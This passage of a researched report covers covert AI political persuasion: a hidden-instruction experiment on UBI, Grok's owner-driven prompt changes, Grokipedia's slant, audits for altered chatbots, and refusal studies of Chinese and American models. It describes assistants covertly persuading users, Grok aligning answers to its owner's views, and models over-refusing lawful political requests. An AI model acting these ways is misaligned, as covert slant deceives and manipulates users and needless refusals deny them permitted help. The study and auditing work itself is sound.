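After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention. The assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

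A short calculation gives the effect on the people the message did reach. Some mentions of UBI did not argue the assigned side, so the relevant figure is that the instruction raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone it did not reach, then

0.034 SD = 0.51 × (effect on those reached)

and the effect on those reached is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues get 0.068 from unrounded numbers, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

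Limited reach explains only part of the gap. If the hidden message had been as strong as the open conversation, reaching 51% of people would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). Missing half the audience therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold difference, and the weaker message accounts for the remaining factor of roughly five. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about UBI when it raised the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More contact did not obviously help. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for UBI received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

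Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before answering, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. But these people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In an earlier trial on the same platform, in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so the subject was certain to come up. Under a hidden instruction, the assistant argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health, while it gave others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the UBI effect. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, and after nine weeks the effect was indistinguishable from zero. A company that controls an assistant can decide what it says about a subject, but has much less control over whether users discuss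 it.

### What suspicion does to persuasion

Although the instruction was gentle, participants in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company would lose users if its assistant manipulated them. That is plausible, especially for blunter attempts like Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The hidden-persuasion group used and trusted the assistant about as much as the other participants did, and because everyone was paid to use it, we can't tell who would otherwise have stopped.

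Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

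DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more partisan warning. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party. The warning with the photograph reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and participants who received it wrote more and argued back more.

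A third message, saying only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, had no effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it did have an effect. The most likely reason is that their warning described a chatbot that might be trying to manipulate the reader, while the third message described a well-meant tool with flaws. This is a guess, because the topics and measures also differed.

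Suspicion makes people resist true claims as well as false ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful, but the warning still made it less effective at correcting mistakes. A politician could therefore make supporters less receptive to chatbots by calling the chatbots biased. Training may be a better defence if it helps people judge what they read. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people played a model in training reduced their susceptibility to AI persuasion without changing their trust in AI.

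These findings matter for the UBI experiment because its consent form said that participants might encounter persuasive information. That may have made them wary and reduced the effect of the hidden persuasion. But the people who had the open conversation signed the same form, so it can hardly explain a tenfold difference between the two effects.

### From users to an electorate

How much a shift of 1 percentage point among users would matter in an election depends on how many voters use the assistant. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). The share for a single company can be far smaller. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos estimated that about 4% of American adults had used Claude in a given week in April 2026. Multiplying the 1-point shift and its interval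 by the share of users gives the following.

| Assistants with the hidden instruction | Share of voters using them | Shift across all voters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 0.5 pp | −0.8 to 1.9 |
| One large provider (assumed share) | 20% | 0.2 pp | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| One provider with Claude's weekly reach | 4% | 0.04 pp | −0.06 to 0.15 |

This assumes that users are as likely to vote as everyone else, that nobody else is affected, and that the assistant argues against each user's existing view, as it did in the experiment. But a company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way, and users who already agreed would have no vote to change. On an evenly split question that halves the figures again, so the shift would be about 0.25 points even if every chatbot took part. Each switched vote counts twice towards the margin, because one side loses it and the other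 gains it, so the margin would change by about half a point.

Half a point decides some elections, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close one. The interval includes both no effect and one several times larger. A half-point shift would probably go unnoticed in election results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, which counts against large effects but does little to rule out one of half a point.

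### Would a more determined company do better?

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may not be able to persuade covertly as much as many people fear. That seems right for a campaign like theirs, but they tested only one issue, with a cautious instruction and only a system prompt.

The researchers expect even smaller effects on polarised issues, where people's minds are harder to change. There would often be fewer chances to persuade people, too. On their platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. But a company that wanted to help a party could reach far more people by slightly slanting every answer about crime, health or the economy, rather than focusing on one policy. The researchers reply that outside auditors would detect a slant across many topics more easily. That helps only if someone runs the audits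 and acts on any bias they find.

Besides editing the system prompt, a company could train the model to be more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training added little to commercial models. The effect of steering the assistant towards slanted sources is less certain. The experiment did not test it, and a reader may trust a cited article more than a chatbot's passing remark.

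The study's most important limitation is its cautious instruction. Two sentences per conversation is very little, and an owner willing to accept some complaints could let the assistant argue at length. Some evidence suggests users would dislike this. The researchers replayed 437 real opening messages with a blunter instruction and had another model predict which reply people would prefer. It chose the subtle reply 67% of the time. Nobody knows how many customers a popular assistant would lose.

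The experiment also measured only opinions, and its chatbot always argued against the user's views. In the petition experiments, however, most of the signatures that chatbots gained came from people who already agreed. The eight-week experiment therefore doesn't rule out that an assistant could influence an election by quietly reminding only one party's supporters to vote.

### How often people bring up politics

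A chatbot has its best chance to persuade when the user raises politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, made up 5.75% of the conversations. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, level with home furnishing. It reports that only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of all US conversations, close to the September figure. Interest does rise near an election. In eight states with primaries in May, the political share grew by about 20% relative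 to states that voted later.

Political conversations can be a tiny part of what chatbots do and still reach a large part of the electorate. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That result can be consistent with Anthropic's numbers because the survey counted people, while Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a week and asks about the ballot once a year counts as a person who asked, even though only about 0.2% of their conversations are about voting. Claude's users may also be atypical, since they turn to it largely for work and study.

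### Voters who ask for advice

The problem that defeated the hidden campaign doesn't arise when someone asks a chatbot how to vote. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, NPR reported in October 2026. Other voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Those are probably also the races where a chatbot's answer is most likely to change a vote. A Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop a Republican from becoming mayor asked Claude for strategic options, and it told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

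Developers generally try to prevent answers like that, with mixed success. For McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five declined at first to recommend anyone. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that after the reporters said they were in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative within two or three prompts. Google's Gemini did not, and none of the five gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that the test set out to elicit a particular response and did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic said that Claude's lists followed the criteria in the prompts. Both points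 are fair, but it is not unusual for a voter to be in a hurry.

Wrong facts are a more common problem than unwanted advice. NPR also reported a study of seven AI services for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Results varied widely by product. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may not have been active, because part of the testing bypassed its normal app. The non-profit said its own comparison had found the versions inside and outside the app similar.

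Chatbots can do even worse on questions about candidates. Schaul and Duncan report that the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and received more than 3,000. In 48% of cases, the chatbot failed to give the address's congressional district, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. This is partly because a model's training stops at a certain date, so, as Anthropic explains, Claude can get information on newer candidates only by searching the web. But searching also introduces errors, and the Post traced many mistakes to websites that also seemed to be written with AI.

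Better sources appear to help. During the 2024 campaign, researchers built a voter guide that answered questions using Ballotpedia, a non-partisan reference site on American elections, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that the guide's users chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who relied on their usual sources, and were more likely to say they intended to vote.

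## Grok and Grokipedia: how an owner changes what an AI says

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. People can use it like any other chatbot or address it in a post on X, Musk's social network. On X it acts as an agent, replying in public without an employee approving the reply first. Musk describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", but its political answers changed repeatedly during 2025, sometimes within days of a complaint from him. xAI has published many of Grok's instructions, so outsiders know more about these changes than about similar decisions at other companies.

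### Four incidents in 2025

In February, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). The employee was probably reacting to Grok telling some users that Musk "spreads lies". Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was never involved, and that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. He took this as a sign that letting users see the prompt works. It did here, but if his account is right, one employee could change Grok's answers for everybody without anyone else reviewing the change.

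In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) cites news reports in which xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change that violated the company's core values. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, a staff member acting alone had added a warning on the subject to the system prompt. xAI never published the altered prompt, so people noticed the change only because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction that applied only to conversations about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

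The company itself made the changes in July. In June, Grok had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. After a user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. An earlier prompt had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) that the new prompt, from around 6 July, went further by telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Grok soon told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

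Within days Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, more or less conceding that the instruction had contributed. On 11 July it told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The withdrawn instruction had asked for well-supported claims, and presumably nobody at the company wanted praise of Hitler. Graham and colleagues saw a similar spillover in their fine-tuning experiments, where training on one subject shifted a model's answers on others.

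xAI also released a new model that month, Grok 4, and users who read the reasoning it displays saw it look up Musk's opinions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango. The wording mattered too. When the question was whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok drew on a range of sources and set out arguments for and against. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. On the New York mayoral election it found that he had not posted about the race, and then warned that one candidate's proposals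 "could conflict with Elon's vision".

The prompt contained no instruction to do any of this. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Web search also caused another fault. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and said that it was also working on a fix to the model. If xAI's explanation is right, Musk's views reached Grok's answers without anyone deliberately putting them there. The same could happen with any chatbot that searches the web and whose owner often states opinions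 in public.

### The New York Times test

Screenshots are a poor guide to how much a chatbot's answers have changed, because people share the strangest ones. The New York Times tested Grok more systematically. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. This isolates the effect of the prompts, provided that the underlying model stays the same. The newspaper examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025).

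One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. According to the passage that FlowingData quotes, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Those shares work out to at least 21 questions that moved right and roughly 14 that moved left.

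Grok's answers also shifted unevenly over time. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved them well to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days.

A few sentences in a prompt can evidently change a chatbot's answers to most political questions, but xAI had much less control over the direction of the change. Its instructions described attitudes, such as distrust of the media, but not positions on abortion or taxes. The model probably derived those from what it had learned in training. That would explain why answers moved right on some subjects and not on others, but not why a third of the answers moved left.

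Correcting a single answer seems easier. When a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WBUR reports that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. But covering all of politics this way would take an enormous number of corrections.

More than once, Musk complained, promised a fix and got answers closer to his views. This doesn't prove that he ordered each change, and Quiroz-Gutierrez considered it unclear whether he was behind them. Grok's treatment of Musk himself also changed. In February 2025 it told Fortune that he "amplifies disinformation". After xAI launched Grokipedia that autumn, Gizmodo reported that Grok rated him smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

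xAI also sells a version called "Unprompted Grok" to businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions. On the same 41 questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the best evidence that most of the slant on X in mid-2025 came from the prompt and not from training. It also means that xAI could have offered the more neutral version to the public and chose not to. There is an obvious commercial reason for treating the two groups differently. People who buy software "don't want surprises", as Willison told the Associated Press. But the business version can't clear the model entirely, since Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions with no instruction to do so.

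The newspaper measured Grok's answers but didn't measure their effect on readers. That effect may well be larger than in the eight-week experiment, because people on X ask Grok about politics directly.

### An encyclopedia that Grok writes

On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Volunteers write Wikipedia and argue about it in public, whereas Grok writes Grokipedia and readers can only suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

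Much of the first edition still came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected almost all of the 885,279 articles available at launch and found that about 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed most from Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also used weaker sources, with 5.5% of its articles citing at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. That measure favours Wikipedia, but outside ratings also found Grokipedia's sources weaker. PolitiFact examined passages that differed from Wikipedia's and found that the new text was not supported by citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

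For the most detailed comparison of political content, Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, took the biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It reads one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. The lean of a biography is the difference between the two averages:

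lean = average probability (supports conservatives) − average probability (supports liberals)

The lean shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so a positive number means Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author wrote it.

Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 that prohibits abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Wikipedia's sentence reports only the signing. Grokipedia's begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability that the author is conservative rises from 0.000005 to 0.9999996. In a biography of 100 sentences, this change alone would raise the lean by about 0.01. DeWine's whole biography shifts by 0.126, from 0.056 to 0.182, as if about 13 in every 100 sentences had changed in the same way. The average shift for Republicans is the same in the February 2026 figures.

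| | 572 Republicans | 590 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of biographies that moved right | 89% | 53% |
| Change in "supports conservatives" | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in "supports liberals" | +0.002 | +0.043 |
| Average lean shift | 0.126 | 0.001 |

Biographies of Republicans became more one-sided, while those of Democrats gained about as much conservative-sounding text as liberal-sounding text. The results for the same people were almost identical in November, after an apparent partial rewrite of Grokipedia in March.

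The politicians' ideology explains this pattern better than their party does. For 1,022 of them, Koch and Posztos had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to about +1 for the most conservative. A one-point rise in the score goes with a rise in lean of 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as much. The difference between the two encyclopedias follows a line:

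lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A conservative at +0.5 moves right by 0.18, and a liberal at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of roughly −0.3, which is close to the Democrats' average, so that average hardly changes. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. But stretching alone wouldn't move a politician at zero, and the formula moves her 0.067 to the right. Few politicians score near zero, so that figure is less certain than the line's slope.

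### The owner's bias or the politician's voice

Musk's politics could be responsible. Koch and Posztos tested one version of this idea using America PAC, the political committee through which he has backed candidates. They compared 27 Republicans in races where it had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies shifted by 0.172 and the second's by 0.156, a difference of 0.016 that is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.039 to 0.072). During the campaign, Grok also did not edit the articles of Musk-backed candidates more often than those of the other group.

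This makes it unlikely that xAI strongly favoured those candidates in particular. It provides little evidence about a general preference for conservatives, because an owner with that preference would not need to single out the people he funds. The groups were also small, and the result is consistent with those candidates receiving an extra shift up to half the size of the one other Republicans receive.

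Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may instead write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. This would explain the steeper slope, since the most liberal politicians move left while conservatives move right, and nobody at xAI would have to intend it. It fits less well with the results of *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), in which four language models, including Grok, rated articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. If Grok wrote as a supporter of every politician, the ratings should be favourable for politicians on all sides. The ratings of Grokipedia's articles were favourable overall, but especially so for politicians on the economic right and less so for socially liberal ones, whereas the ratings of Wikipedia's articles favoured socially liberal politicians.

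All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. Together, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Their agreement on which encyclopedia is more biased is more convincing than the percentages, which depend heavily on the model. Claude rated only 25% of all articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral.

Koch and Posztos's classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes what the politician stands for, and this weakness affects both explanations. DeWine has long opposed abortion, and some readers would find the phrase informative. Wikipedia's slope probably reflects such descriptions, and part of Grokipedia's may as well. The ratio hardly changed among articles of similar length on the two sites, so length is not the whole explanation. A simple count also found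 more phrases typical of Republican congressional speeches in Grokipedia's Republican biographies, but not in its Democratic ones.

Having other companies' models write the same biographies would help identify the cause of the slope. If ChatGPT's versions had the same slope, a tendency common to language models would be enough to explain it. If only Grok's did, xAI's training or instructions would be the more likely cause. For now, the slope looks more like a tendency of the model, and the smaller shift to the right more like xAI's influence, but neither explanation is established.

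### Readers, other chatbots and a silent freeze

Grokipedia received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Its articles also reach people when other chatbots retrieve them. A March 2026 analysis found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. Someone who avoids Grok for political reasons may therefore still get a biography that Grok wrote, through another company's chatbot.

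DiResta and Robertson also found that Grokipedia had stopped changing. In its first months, it typically accepted or rejected a suggested edit in about three minutes. They could find no accepted or rejected edits after 24 April 2026, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August. The article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, did not mention the company's stock-market launch in June. xAI did not announce that editing had stopped. Thirteen volunteers had together submitted nearly 40,000 suggestions, but only xAI could restart the process.

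In late September, Grok was again rechecking articles and processing readers' suggestions, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). A redesigned version 0.3 followed, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Felapton (2026) noticed that Grokipedia now listed people who had died since April as dead, but that many errors remained on less prominent pages. In November, Adair (2026) also found many errors in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, but said Grok was good at finding obscure facts.

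### Detecting a changed chatbot

Published prompts are the easiest safeguard. They exposed the February change, and in July they let Willison see exactly which lines xAI had added. They did not help in May, when xAI did not publish the altered prompt, or with Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, which no prompt had requested.

Asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly, as the New York Times did, can reveal a change in its answers and the direction of that change, whatever the cause. Developers use similar question sets to test their own models for neutrality. But most surveys require answers in a particular format, and a chatbot may refuse to comply. A later version of Grok's prompt allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan answer on subjective political questions.

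Kröger and Barkett tested a statistical audit that needs neither the prompt nor a fixed set of answers. An auditor asks a chatbot a few open-ended questions many times, then does the same later. A second program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor measures how similar the two batches' averages are. To find out whether the difference could be chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies to each question between the two batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches as different as the real ones, the chatbot has probably changed.

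The method was right in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of change. It worked even when the altered prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the questions were about politics in general. With Grok 4, Kröger and Barkett added a conservative Christian worldview to the prompt that xAI had published. The audit flagged all 37 comparisons that involved the altered prompt and none of the 13 that did not. However, this test covered only one, fairly blunt alteration.

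The audit is so sensitive that even a spelling mistake in a prompt can trigger it, so it would probably react to many harmless updates too. At a 5% threshold, it would also raise an alarm in about one in 20 checks where nothing had changed. It does not show whether the new answers are more left-wing, more right-wing or just longer, so someone would still have to read them or ask the chatbot a set of political questions. It also needs replies saved before the change, so it cannot reveal a slant that a chatbot has had since its release.

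## Government rules on political answers, and how developers test for neutrality

xAI needed nobody's permission to rewrite Grok's instructions. In China, a company must satisfy the government about its chatbot's political answers before the public can use it. The US government has no such power over chatbots in general, but since July 2025 it has tried to influence them through the contracts it signs. The European Union (EU) mostly leaves the content of answers alone and restricts how AI systems may influence people. Within these limits, developers write their own rules for political answers and, for the most part, grade their own models.

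### China's rules and checks

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. In 2024, 238 services did so.

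Euronews (2024) reported that officials were also testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba on political topics and on President Xi Jinping. A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets basic safety requirements for these services. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a provider needs one bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions from the first bank and may refuse at most 5% of 300 from the second, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, so only some of the questions concern politics.

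Checks continue after release. Between April and July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign in which companies strengthened their filters for politically sensitive content.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's 2025 model refused about 36% of the time, and the 2023 model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

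Training text could explain part of this, because decades of censorship have removed a lot from the Chinese web. But if it were the main cause, switching to English should have closed most of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, and it didn't. The gap was smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which points towards deliberate restriction. ChatGLM, based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10% of the time. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single early model, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

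Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later isolated the role of the country more clearly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. These are the shares of English-language requests that the models explicitly refused.

| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
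|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with one in a Chinese city and recommended official channels instead.

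The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help with organising people (59.7%) than with expressing an opinion (32.6%). This held even when the activity supported the government (53.7% and 23.6%). Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media were similarly more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that merely criticised officials. The chatbots were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet in a separate test, three of the four models correctly classified 95% of such requests as not organising people. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much as a precaution, because letting a forbidden answer through is worse for them than withholding a permitted one. They can't rule out other causes, such as safety training that also makes the models refuse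 political requests.

Counting only refusals understates the restriction. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a related shift in models that also read images. An answer that repeats the official position is harder to notice than a refusal, so the user has less reason to look elsewhere. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots, when answering in Chinese, gave Beijing's position on sensitive subjects even though the test accounts' location was New York.

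### Slant in downloaded and American models

American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own servers. The assistant in the eight-week persuasion experiment, for instance, ran mainly on DeepSeek V3.2. A company that runs a downloaded model avoids any filter on the developer's servers, but the model keeps whatever training put into its parameters.

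Some of the censorship is in the model's parameters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it, which are smaller models trained to imitate its answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Qwen 2.5, refused requests about China 14.6 points more often than requests about other countries. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show how much Qwen contributed. Even if Llama had no gap, Qwen's would be about 29 points, less than half the gap of the four larger Chinese models. This is consistent with downloading removing part of the restriction, but Qwen 2.5 is also smaller and older than those four models, so the comparison is loose.

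Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions censored in China. A company that uses a Chinese model to write code has little reason to retrain it, but one that uses it to summarise the news or answer students' questions should at least test it, in more than one language.

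Avoiding Chinese models does not entirely remove the problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports on a study in Nature whose researchers found Chinese state media in a widely used collection of training text. After they trained an older Llama model on 6,400 examples of such news, it gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. They could not repeat this with commercial models, so they asked those the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's were 84% of the time.

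American models also apply other countries' speech restrictions to people who don't live there. Osmonbekov describes tests for the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten models for political criticism, and on average the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals. Neither study found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated an American model.

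### America's purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two "unbiased AI principles". Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The exception for visible judgements makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule, because a company with a slanted system prompt could argue that it complies by having published the prompt.

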